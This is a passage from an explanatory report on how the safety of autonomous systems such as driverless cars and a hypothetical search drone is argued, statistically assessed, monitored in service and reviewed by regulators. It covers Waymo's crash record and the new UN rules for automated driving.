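The 3/p rule leaves out everything the engineers knew before the system began operating. Bayes' theorem can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible accident rate. Hardly anyone can justify one, so assessors often choose a convenient distribution instead. When a record contains few or no accidents, the shape of that distribution can determine the result.

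Zhao and colleagues avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below this figure". Many prior distributions fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after updating on the miles driven, so the true confidence can't be lower unless the stated belief or the model of accidents is wrong.

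In the main example, the developer wants 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers do, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The engineers aimed for a rate 100 times lower, ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and are 90% confident that they achieved it. The worst prior puts that 90% at ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal. It puts the other 10% just above p, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest unsafe car to detect by driving it.

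The odds that the car is good therefore start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. Each mile without a death multiplies them by (1 − ε)/(1 − p), which gives

n ≈ ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles.

This is a quarter of the RAND figure. With only 10% prior confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the requirement rises to 476 million miles. At 50%, the requirement is 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's.

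The prior belief reduces the number of miles needed. In the first case, 69 million miles reduce the doubt from 10% to 5%, but the engineers had to justify 90% confidence before the car went on the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests starting from the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, and finding the share that later proved free of dangerous faults, but a new kind of driving system based on machine learning has only a short record to draw on.

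The method is also severe after even one death. Under the worst prior, a good car is nearly perfect and would almost never have killed anyone. With the lowest rate the example allows (10⁻¹⁵ per mile), the formula then requires about 1.6 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence.

### Letting each safe period justify the next

A regulator may not need to know a system's lifetime accident rate before allowing a small trial. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) ask how likely the system is to complete the next period of operation without a mishap. If that is likely enough, operation can go ahead for that period, and the experience gained may justify a longer one.

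Let P be the confidence, before operation begins, that the system has no design fault that could cause a mishap. If there is such a fault, suppose that it causes a mismanaged trip with probability q each time. After T safe trips, the probability of another kT safe trips is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T + kT)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T].

Nobody knows q, so the method uses whichever value gives the lowest chance of future operation without a mishap. With P at 90% and k at 5, the worst case is a fault that had a 69% chance of staying hidden so far but has a 16% chance of staying hidden over the longer period ahead. Even then, the system has a 94% chance of completing five times as many trips as it already has without a mishap.

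Suppose the search drone has a simple, separate device that brings it down if it leaves the search area, and the developer is 92% confident that the device has no design fault (again, an illustrative figure). After 100 searches without a mishap from this device, the team can be 95% confident that the next 500 will also be free of such mishaps. To be equally confident about only the next 100 searches, the team needs to start with 82% confidence that the device has no design fault. For the next 10,000, it needs to start with about 95%, so the record adds almost nothing.

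A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. Bishop and colleagues describe test cars that each drive 10,000 kilometres a month. The developer is 80% confident that the cars cause at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, a rate that makes the chance of an accident in a short trial practically zero. The developer also wants 90% confidence that each stage will pass without an accident. Under these conditions k is 3. One car drives for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. After those 13 car-months, the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months.

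When a factory adds cars to the fleet at a steady rate, an allowance of five times the past driving lasts only about 1.45 times as long as the fleet has already been operating. After five years of operation, the allowance would last 7.2 years, but opening a second identical factory at that point would cut this to 5.8. The developer can plan for this by increasing production in stages.

The argument depends on four assumptions:

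- The prior confidence is deserved. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control software was certain to destroy it. Both had gone through expensive development and checking.
- Future trips resemble past ones. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer operation to predict winter, which is the same gap as in the drone's trial report.
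- The system itself does not change.
- No mishap has happened yet. A single one removes all the confidence, because the method allows only for a perfect record.

These assumptions are reasonable for a driverless truck in a mine, which does one job in a closed area. For cars on public roads, they hold only in the early stages. Even an acceptably safe car will have an accident eventually, and the method cannot distinguish an unlucky accident from one that shows the car is unsafe. After many accidents, ordinary statistics can determine whether the car is acceptably safe. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that they have no adequate method for the years in between.

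### When the software or the city changes

Strictly, every software update starts a new record. If a new release has driven 10 million miles without a death, the 3/p rule supports an upper limit no lower than 3 deaths per 10 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. Developers would like to count the old version's miles as well.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, show that more safe operation of an old version can reduce confidence in a new one, even if the new version is probably no worse. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that version B is at least as safe as version A, but knows nothing about the cases in which B is less safe. In the worst case, B is less safe exactly when A is excellent and B is not quite good enough. Further evidence that A is excellent then makes this case more probable.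 In one of their examples, guaranteed confidence in B rises until A has completed about 500 million trips without failure, and then starts to fall.

A stronger belief removes the paradox. The assessor has to be confident that B is no worse than A however safe A really is, which Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call unconditional improvement. They prove that, as A's failure-free record grows without limit, the guaranteed confidence in B approaches

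φ(1 − ε)^m / [φ(1 − ε)^m + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^m],

where φ is the confidence that the change did no harm and m is the number of trips B has made. Before B's first trip, this equals φ. However good the old record is, it can't guarantee more confidence in the new version than the assessor has in the change itself. The rest of the formula is the same as in the earlier example, so with φ at 90% and the same targets, B would need 69 million miles of its own to reach 95%.

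Some changes justify this belief. If the drone's manufacturer adds a thermal camera that can raise alerts but cannot cancel them, the new version should miss only people the old one would also have missed. It may raise more false alerts, which need a separate argument. Retraining the detector on winter photographs gives no such guarantee. Most updates to a learned driver seem closer to retraining, so the proof covers the easier part of the problem.

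When a system moves to a new city, its trips change even if the system does not, so its old record may be a poor guide to its safety there. According to Waymo, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles on comparable roads in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's cars have 0.56 in Phoenix and 0.67 in San Francisco. The cars' highest rate, 0.86, is in Los Angeles, where people crash less than in three of the other four cities. A city's human crash rate therefore does little to predict how often the cars will crash there. None of the five cities gets much snow, so the record cannot show how the cars would handle it.

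### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has the most useful public record because it publishes its mileage as well as its crashes. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about 183 crashes, compared with the 1,024 that the benchmark predicts for human drivers.

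Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (September 2026) reports a reduction in crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. The 95% figure is based on about three such crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%, though even 85% would be a large improvement.

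The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The three researchers began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with the federal regulator between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents that were not really crashes, and crashes that happened during manual driving or on private property, which left 736. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. If no two of them agreed, all three discussed the crash. They judged that 22% were definitely or possibly reportable, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with no driver.

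| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021–2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes counted | Any reported injury | Any that a reasonable person would report to the police |
| Waymo crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 68% lower |

For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure. The 68% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Results by city ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 3% higher in Austin, though Austin had only two Waymo crashes. The reduction in San Francisco was 35%.

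Both analyses also suggest that a car can avoid most of its own mistakes more easily than it can avoid being hit by an inattentive driver behind it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars drove into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than people did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions and 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes.

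The IIHS study is independent, but its data came from Waymo. The company wrote the crash reports, which the law requires, and voluntarily supplied its mileage. Other operators don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and says that federal data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

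### Which crashes, and which human drivers?

The comparison depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. If Teoh and colleagues had included only the crashes they considered definitely reportable, Waymo's rate would have been 0.5 per million miles. If they had included all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in their sample, it would have been 7.4, well above the human rate of 4.06. Including them all would have been unfair, since people rarely report a scraped bumper and Waymo had to. The researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo, and their decisions fit the available evidence fairly well, with police involvement appearing in 68% of the crashes they called reportable and 16% of those they did not.

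The human figure is just as sensitive. Waymo starts with police records and raises the number of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people don't report. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. Both adjustments are reasonable, and both make Waymo look better. Without the first, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Comparing Waymo's rate of 0.67 with the unadjusted human rate of 1.49 from the IIHS study is probably too harsh on Waymo, but it still gives a reduction of 55%. The size of the advantage is uncertain, but only a much larger error would eliminate it.

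The average human driver may be too low a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues note that beating this average doesn't by itself make a car "safe". The average is the right comparison for predicting what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic. An alert and sober driver would be a better standard for deciding whether a car drives as well as it should, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. A comparison with newer cars is a partial substitute. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent models.

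Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures. In 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, nobody was inside the Waymo car, and those crashes were less likely to injure anyone. This can explain only part of the difference, because airbags in a Waymo car inflate whether or not it has passengers, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle.

### Deaths and other gaps in the record

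The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, but human drivers would have had only about one in 50 million miles on the same roads. Cars no safer than human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same record.

Waymo's 271 million miles are misleadingly close to RAND's 275 million, because RAND's figure requires a record with no deaths and a system that stays the same. Waymo's total combines many software releases, since dividing the miles among them would leave too few for a useful comparison. Waymo includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category and says it has not yet driven enough to analyse them separately. It also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.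 These results support a favourable prior belief only if the simulation is realistic.

The comparison with human drivers leaves out some events. Waymo's published rates exclude motorways, where it has driven relatively little, and crashes involving its parked cars. They also exclude crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If a Waymo car stops suddenly and two others collide while avoiding it, the regulator may receive a report, but the comparison excludes the crash because police data on human drivers would not include the untouched car either. Crash rates also omit traffic offences and near misses, which could warn of future accidents. Companies can track these events separately with safety performance indicators.

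A crash count also gives equal weight to very different events. In 2023 a car operated by Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo, hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and then dragged them along the road. This added only one crash to Cruise's total, but the dragging probably made the injuries worse, and it exposed a dangerous response that no average would have revealed. Cruise stopped driverless operation that October.

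The search drone's record would have a more basic gap, because it would leave out people who were never found. Suppose that after a year of real searches, rescuers have found 25 people on ground the drone had covered, and the drone had raised an alert for 23 of them. That 92% appears to support Goal 1 directly, but people who are hard for a drone to see may also be hard for a search party to find. The true rate is therefore probably lower, and more searches of the same kind would not correct the estimate.

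## How is the argument kept valid once the system is in service?

A reviewer approves a safety case based on predictions about how people will use the system and what it will encounter. Once the system is in service, those predictions can stop being true while the safety case stays the same.

In this illustrative example, the search drone is three years past its first real search. Sheep no longer graze the moor, so much of the short grass has given way to deep heather, where the detector finds people less often. The manufacturer has issued detector version 3.3, but the trial report still describes version 3.2. The developer assumed the camera would hold its focus for years, but its focus has begun to drift. The operators have started flying at 60 metres instead of 40 because they cover the ground faster and nothing has gone wrong so far.

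Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use the term "practical drift" for changes like the higher flights. People relax a precaution to get better performance, no accident follows, and the new practice comes to seem safe. Denney and Pai compare this to driving with traffic that exceeds the speed limit, which is not always unsafe but is riskier in general. Changes to the moor are a different kind of drift, because they happen outside the system and the team doesn't choose them. A good safety record can encourage practical drift, since the team keeps flying high because it has not had an accident.

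### Dynamic safety cases

Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed that developers keep the safety case up to date for as long as the system operates. Habli, in *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, describes a repeating cycle of four activities:

- identify the sources of uncertainty in the case;
- monitor the operating data that bear on them;
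- analyse the data and update confidence in the affected claims;
- respond by changing the system, the case or both.

*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) treats revision as a routine part of a dynamic case. It contrasts this with the traditional view, in which a case justifies approval for service and should rarely change afterwards. On that view, a developer who revises the argument after operation begins is admitting that it was invalid from the start, which gives developers a reason to leave an outdated argument unchanged.

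Diemert's doctoral dissertation, *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2026), defines a dynamic assurance case partly by its purpose, which is to reassess confidence after every change and use the result to decide whether to deploy the system or keep operating it.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to connect the safety case to operating data through safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the case, and crossing the threshold counts against that claim. The average length of a rescue search, for example, is a safety performance indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

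The standard distinguishes leading indicators, which give early warning, from lagging ones, which count bad outcomes such as crashes. The drone might have one of each (with illustrative thresholds):

- Leading: on any flight, no more than 5% of the camera's images have light levels outside the range in the trials. This is tied to the claim that the team uses the drone within its operating domain.
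- Lagging: of the last 25 people found on ground the drone had covered, it failed to raise an alert for no more than three. This is tied to Goal 1, the claim that the drone raises an alert for at least 90 in 100 people in view.

The lagging indicator is closer to what the team cares about, but it is slow and imprecise. At 25 finds a year, a drone that detects exactly 90% of people would exceed the limit of three misses in about 24% of years. One that detects only 80% would stay within the limit in about 23% of years. A stricter limit would catch more bad drones but cause more false alarms. The leading indicator can give a warning on the first dark afternoon, but poor light does not prove that the drone missed anyone.

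Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that an indicator can also stay within its threshold while the claim is false. For example, the light level could be perfect on a day when every lost walker is under bracken.

### Deriving monitors from the argument

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, use the safety argument to decide what to monitor, whereas developers often rely on engineering judgement or monitor whatever data are available. Before deployment, the developer asks what could foreseeably happen in operation to defeat each goal, item of evidence and piece of context in the argument. For each of these potential defeaters, the developer states what evidence would show that it had come true, how to monitor for that evidence, and what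 result should trigger a response.

One example is the object detector of a self-driving car. A trigger occurs if the detector misses over 10% more pedestrians per 1,000 miles than it did in tests. The car far exceeded its safety requirement in tests, so this trigger can give a warning while the car still meets the requirement. Other triggers are an unapproved software version and a camera that hasn't been calibrated for six months.

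The same procedure applied to the drone's small argument might give the following monitors, again with illustrative thresholds.

| Part of the case | Challenge | Monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1: detection on real searches | The drone misses more people than expected | Record of people found on ground it had covered | More than three of the last 25 without an alert |
| Context 1: operating domain | The team flies in other conditions | Flight log of height, wind and light | Any flight above 45 metres |
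| Strategy 1: from trials to real searches | Lost walkers are harder to see than volunteers | Clothing and position of each person found | More than a third lying under cover |
| Solution 1: trial report | The report describes a different detector | Version stamp on the images | Any version except 3.2 |

The flight log would show the practical drift to 60 metres, even if no search had failed. The monitor for Strategy 1 covers the argument's weakest step and needs only a form for rescuers to fill in. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy count such procedures as monitors, along with sensors and software.

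When a monitor reaches its trigger, the responsible organisation assesses which parts of the safety case are affected. It then either records a rebuttal or takes action, such as restricting where the system operates or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. If the system keeps operating with a restriction, that restriction has to appear at the top of the safety case.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy would accept a rebuttal that other sensors compensated for the fault, or that it arose in unusual conditions that are unlikely to recur. The second rebuttal is easy to abuse because almost every missed walker will have been lying somewhere unusual, so an organisation that wants to keep flying could explain away each miss separately. It would be safer to have someone outside the team check the rebuttals for a pattern.

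The method's main advantage is that it gives a reason for every monitor, so a reviewer can look for parts of the argument that have no monitor. It can't supply a monitor for a challenge that nobody foresees. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate the method with a simplified example and leave evaluating its effectiveness in real operation to later studies.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A triggered monitor tells the developer that a claim is in doubt, but not how much confidence in it should change. One way to calculate this is subjective logic, which represents an opinion about a claim by three numbers that add up to 1: belief that it is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. Given r observations in favour and s against, they are

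belief = r / (r + s + W), disbelief = s / (r + s + W), uncertainty = W / (r + s + W).

W is a constant, usually 2, that determines how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. With no observations, uncertainty is 1. For the drone's 185 detections in 200 passes (illustrative figures, as before), belief is 185/202, or 0.916, disbelief is 0.074 and uncertainty is 0.010. A smaller trial with 37 detections in 40 passes has the same detection rate of 92.5%, but its uncertainty is nearly five times as high, at 0.048.

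The assessor turns an opinion into a single probability by multiplying the uncertainty by a base rate and adding the result to the belief. The base rate is the probability they would give the claim with no evidence. With a base rate of 0.5, the drone's probability is 0.916 + 0.5 × 0.010 = 0.921. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives the same result if every detection rate is assumed equally likely before any evidence is seen.

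The belief of 0.916 is nearly the detection rate itself, not the chance that Goal 1 is true. On the same Bayesian assumption, the chance that the drone's detection rate in such trials is above 90% is about 86%. If the goal required 95%, the chance of meeting it would be much lower, but a belief calculated from the counts would still be 0.916.

### The cone detector

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) uses these opinions to update a safety case while the system is running. Its example is a driving function that recognises motorway construction sites, and the claim being updated is about how well the function's neural network detects traffic cones. In tests before deployment, the network detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. These counts give a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and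 an uncertainty of 0.0008.

They then ran the detector in a driving simulator and grouped the camera's frames into windows of ten. A frame violates the indicator if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Each window produces its own opinion. Suppose, for illustration, that two frames in a window are violations and eight are not:

- belief that the indicator holds = 8 / (8 + 2 + 2) = 0.667
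- disbelief = 2 / 12 = 0.167
- uncertainty = 2 / 12 = 0.167

Herd and Heinemann want confidence in the claim to rise gradually after a window without violations and to fall at once after any violation. Their rule has two steps. The first, cumulative fusion, combines the window's evidence with the existing evidence for the claim, here by adding the counts. The totals are now 2,342 successes and 108 failures, so belief falls from 0.9558 to 0.9551.

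The second step moves belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the belief that the indicator was violated, and leaves uncertainty unchanged. It challenges the claim with an operator that Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025) developed to represent defeaters in *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*. The simplest rule of this kind would move a fraction of 0.167 of the belief, reducing it from 0.955 to 0.796 and raising disbelief to 0.203.

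A window with no violations would have raised belief by only about 0.0002, so under the same simple rule the detector would need about 870 clean windows to recover from this one. In practice, Herd and Heinemann add uncertainty to the original test result to allow for doubts about the test images. This makes new evidence count for more, so belief recovers faster. How fast it recovers depends heavily on how much uncertainty the assessor chooses to add.

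In the simulation, the detector missed several cones that were probably hidden behind others. Belief in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly. By the end, the opinion was more certain than at the start but less favourable. In another run, which had no violations, belief rose steadily. A short night-time run left considerable uncertainty because it provided little evidence. These runs show that the rule behaves as designed, but they do not test whether the resulting confidence predicts how safely a car will drive.

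### Why not use ordinary Bayesian updating?

Ordinary Bayesian updating would only add the new counts to the old ones. After 2,440 test results, two bad frames would hardly change confidence, even if they are the first sign that something has changed. With little earlier evidence, confidence can even rise despite a violation. Suppose a claim has three successes and one failure, so belief is 3/6, or 0.50. A window with nine good frames and one violation raises it to 12/16, or 0.75. This is reasonable if the frames are a fair sample of an unchanging system, but a safety manager may want any violation to prompt an investigation.

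Denney and Pai keep the ordinary method but also calculate how each change affects the risk. In their example, which uses illustrative numbers, an aircraft uses a neural network to taxi autonomously. The aircraft should stop using the network if it becomes unreliable, and did so in 24 of 32 tests (75%). To free the runway sooner, the operators let the network stay in control for longer than the safety case allows. The developer keeps counting failures against the original requirement so that relaxing the precaution does not hide them.

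The indicator allows two failures in ten taxi operations, and four occur. The Bayesian estimate changes only slightly, to 30 successes in 42, or 71%, but the estimated probability of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, an increase of 49%. This is partly because the failures are also evidence that the runway markings are obscured more often than expected. If the operators then also delay emergency braking, the probability rises to 24 in 100,000, which exceeds the approved limit even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

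Denney and Pai's method estimates the probability of a specified event, which a regulator can compare with a limit. Herd and Heinemann's figure is no longer such a probability after a penalty. A manager can take a belief of 0.80 as a sign that the claim needs attention, but not as an 80% chance that it is true. The figure also depends on the order of events, so a violation yesterday reduces today's belief more than the same violation a year ago. This is sensible for an alarm but makes it awkward to compare two systems with the same total record. Herd and Heinemann describe the two methods as complementary, and it seems best to use theirs to decide when to investigate and Denney and Pai's to estimate the risk.

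### Repeated frames and missing ground truth

The cone detector's update rule assumes the windows are independent, but consecutive frames usually show the same cones from almost the same place. A lorry that hides the cones for several seconds could therefore cause penalties in several windows, and a minute in easy conditions could count as hundreds of successes. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, treat opinions as independent only if they are based on separate information. For overlapping evidence they recommend averaging the opinions, which would stop repeated frames from steadily reducing the uncertainty. Herd and Heinemann plan to model the connection between windows in later work.

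The indicator can also raise confidence when it should not. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never violate the indicator, so belief in a claim based on a 95.66% detection rate would rise. A frame with no cones in range also counts as a success, so driving along an empty road would increase confidence in cone detection. A stricter threshold and a rule to ignore empty frames would reduce both problems. Even then, the calculation would add successful frames to detected cones as though they were the same kind of evidence.

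The most serious limitation is that the simulator has a record of where every cone is. A car on a real road has no such record, so it cannot reliably identify the cones it has missed. Similarly, the search drone cannot reliably detect that it has flown over a walker without raising an alert. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's count of missed pedestrians also requires somebody to discover the misses.

The rescue team could find some misses by having a volunteer check a random sample of the drone's images, or by hiding a dummy on the moor before some flights. However, the volunteer may overlook the same people the drone did, and dummies may be easier to find than walkers. Indicators that need no ground truth, such as the number of low-confidence detections, are available on every flight, but the team would have to show that these indicators correlate with the number of people missed.

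### Which parts of the case to redo

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that maintaining safety cases is mostly manual, costly and prone to error. The paper's framework is meant to automate part of this work. It uses formal verification, in which software checks mathematically whether a model of the system can ever break a rule. The example is a robot that inspects a nuclear store and has to visit four points in order, slow down when radiation passes one threshold and stop when it passes a higher one.

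If the developer changes the properties to be checked, a software tool repeats the probability calculations for the model and rewrites the corresponding goals and evidence in Goal Structuring Notation. Labels on the goals are supposed to link them to monitors in the running robot. If a monitor detects a false assumption, or confidence in a goal falls below a set level such as 0.95, the framework reopens the goal. Engineers then classify the affected goals as valid, invalid or uncertain, and decide what to redo first based on safety and the cost of new evidence.

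Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that works before deployment, and people still add the labels by hand. They leave monitoring, handling later changes, and components that learn to future work. For the search drone, the existing part could help recheck a rule such as "return home if radio contact is lost" whenever somebody changes the flight software. It would not help with the detector, where the drone team's largest doubts are.

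Diemert's dissertation is about the judgement that follows such a change. Diemert objects that people mistake numerical confidence for a probability of failure, and that nobody can say whether a rise from 0.87 to 0.89 should matter. His method, Certus, uses phrases such as "very high belief" instead of numbers. The developer writes rules for combining these phrases, and a rule can depend on an indicator. For the drone, a rule might set belief in Goal 1 to high if the drone has missed no more than three of the last 25 people found, and to low otherwise.

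Such a rule is easier to discuss with a rescue team than a belief of 0.796, but a single extra miss changes the verdict from high to low, and the team still has to choose the threshold. Diemert evaluated Certus with four analyses of the language and a case study of a prototype medical device. These examine, among other things, whether the results respond predictably to changes in inputs and whether the method is practical. Diemert accepts that no test can show that a confidence assessment is correct, because experts may reasonably disagree about the right answer. Diemert also works for the company that sells a tool that includes Certus, and has released the language's software under an open-source licence to avoid a conflict of interest.

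All these methods need someone with the authority to act on the result. Herd and Heinemann expect fleet operators using their method to respond to a drop in confidence by ordering more human oversight or avoiding certain situations. They suggest waiting until the drop has lasted for a set period, so that the fleet does not keep switching between modes. This would reduce unnecessary interruptions but delay the response that the immediate penalty was meant to speed up.

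Even a quick revision of the case is too slow to prevent an accident that has already begun. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, add separate protection to the running system. A monitor checks the learned controller, and a simpler, verified controller takes over if the monitor detects unsafe behaviour. The drone could use this arrangement to return home when the wind exceeds its limit. It would be much less useful for a missed walker, because the drone would first have to detect that somebody was there.

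## How well do reviewers and regulators judge these arguments?

An assurance case protects people only if somebody competent reads it and has the power to reject it. For the search drone, that might be one official who has only an afternoon for the review. For driverless cars, governments are writing the review into law, but they disagree about whether a regulator should judge an argument or only test results.

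### The first global rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, delegates to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. They voted twice on identical rules because two treaties with different members cover vehicle standards. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), participating members of a 1958 agreement voted unanimously in favour. Thirteen members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States, China and Canada, also voted in favour. Under the 1958 agreement, manufacturers can sell a car approved in one member country in all the others without further checks, but the 1998 agreement has no such mutual recognition.

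The version under the 1958 agreement is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) gave formal notice of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the member countries object within six months. It would then take effect at the end of January 2027. Members of the 1998 agreement are expected to start incorporating some or all of the rules into national law. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that a country that decides it can't do so has to give the forum its reasons in writing.

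According to NHTSA's summary, the draft requires the submission of "a valid Safety Case". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's guide to the January draft, describes what the case must contain. The manufacturer must define the operating domain, including road types, speed limits, weather and lighting, and identify the hazards. It must then use claims, arguments and evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. After the cars go into service, the manufacturer must monitor them, report safety problems to the authorities and use what it learns to update its account of the hazards.

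The draft has no numerical pass mark. Its general standard is that the system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". In March, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

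The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, went through the draft clause by clause in its comments to NHTSA. The comments describe five checks on a manufacturer:

- auditors examine its safety management system;
- the authority assesses its test environments, including simulators;
- an independent reviewer examines the safety case, though the draft doesn't specify whether this person may work for the manufacturer;
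- the authority assesses the safety case before the cars go into service;
- each country may run confirmatory tests of its own.

Authorities do much more in these checks than request a document, but they may apply the checks differently. Proposed guidance recorded by GlobalAutoRegs would let manufacturers explain how they apply the "competent and careful" standard, without presuming that any approach is better than another. One company might use statistics on a population of drivers, while another might model how an attentive driver would react in a particular emergency. The two approaches could lead to different conclusions about the same car. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) shows that the guidance meant to make authorities consistent was still a draft when the delegates voted.

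Mutual recognition makes such differences matter more. At the January session, the Swiss delegate asked whether the competence rules for approval authorities would also apply to those receiving another country's approval. The British delegate replied that they would apply only to the authority granting it. One authority's mistake could therefore affect roads in dozens of countries, and manufacturers would have a reason to apply wherever the review is easiest.

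### China and the United States

China has its own standards, which take effect on 1 July 2027. According to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will have to ensure that their systems are as safe as human drivers, and tell buyers about any limitations. Cars will need safe procedures for switching automated driving on and off. A car that depends on a human backup driver must monitor whether that person is ready to take over. The article doesn't mention a safety case. But China's delegate told the UN working group in January that the national regulation was based on the global draft, with additional and more detailed provisions, so China may well require something similar.

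In the United States, nobody reviews a safety case before a car goes on sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and NHTSA investigates if a problem appears later. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that crash reports received since June 2025 have contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls. The United States voted for the global rules, but Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not copy them into its own regulations.

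NHTSA began work in March 2026 on performance requirements for automated driving. By law, a federal safety standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency plans to identify "behavioral competencies", with a test for each, and to finish before President Trump's term ends. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs lists "Safety Case" as a possible chapter. Comments on that guidance are open until July 2027.

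A competency test might require the search drone to detect a dummy in a red jacket on nine of ten passes (an illustrative standard). The manufacturer would know for certain whether the drone had passed, but would learn little about whether it could find a walker dressed in brown under bracken. A safety case would have to address that situation, but two competent reviewers could disagree about whether it did so convincingly. A regulator could use both, with tests setting a minimum and the safety case covering what they miss. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants this combination and told NHTSA that submitting a safety case should not excuse a manufacturer from meeting the ordinary standards.

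### Are there enough qualified reviewers?

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports safety cases in principle but argues that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess them as deeply as the draft requires. It also points out that the draft doesn't specify the independent reviewer's qualifications, how long a review may take, or who is responsible if the reviewer approves an unsafe system. The Alliance's members would benefit from avoiding review before deployment, so its claim about capacity warrants some caution, but its questions about qualifications and responsibility are reasonable.

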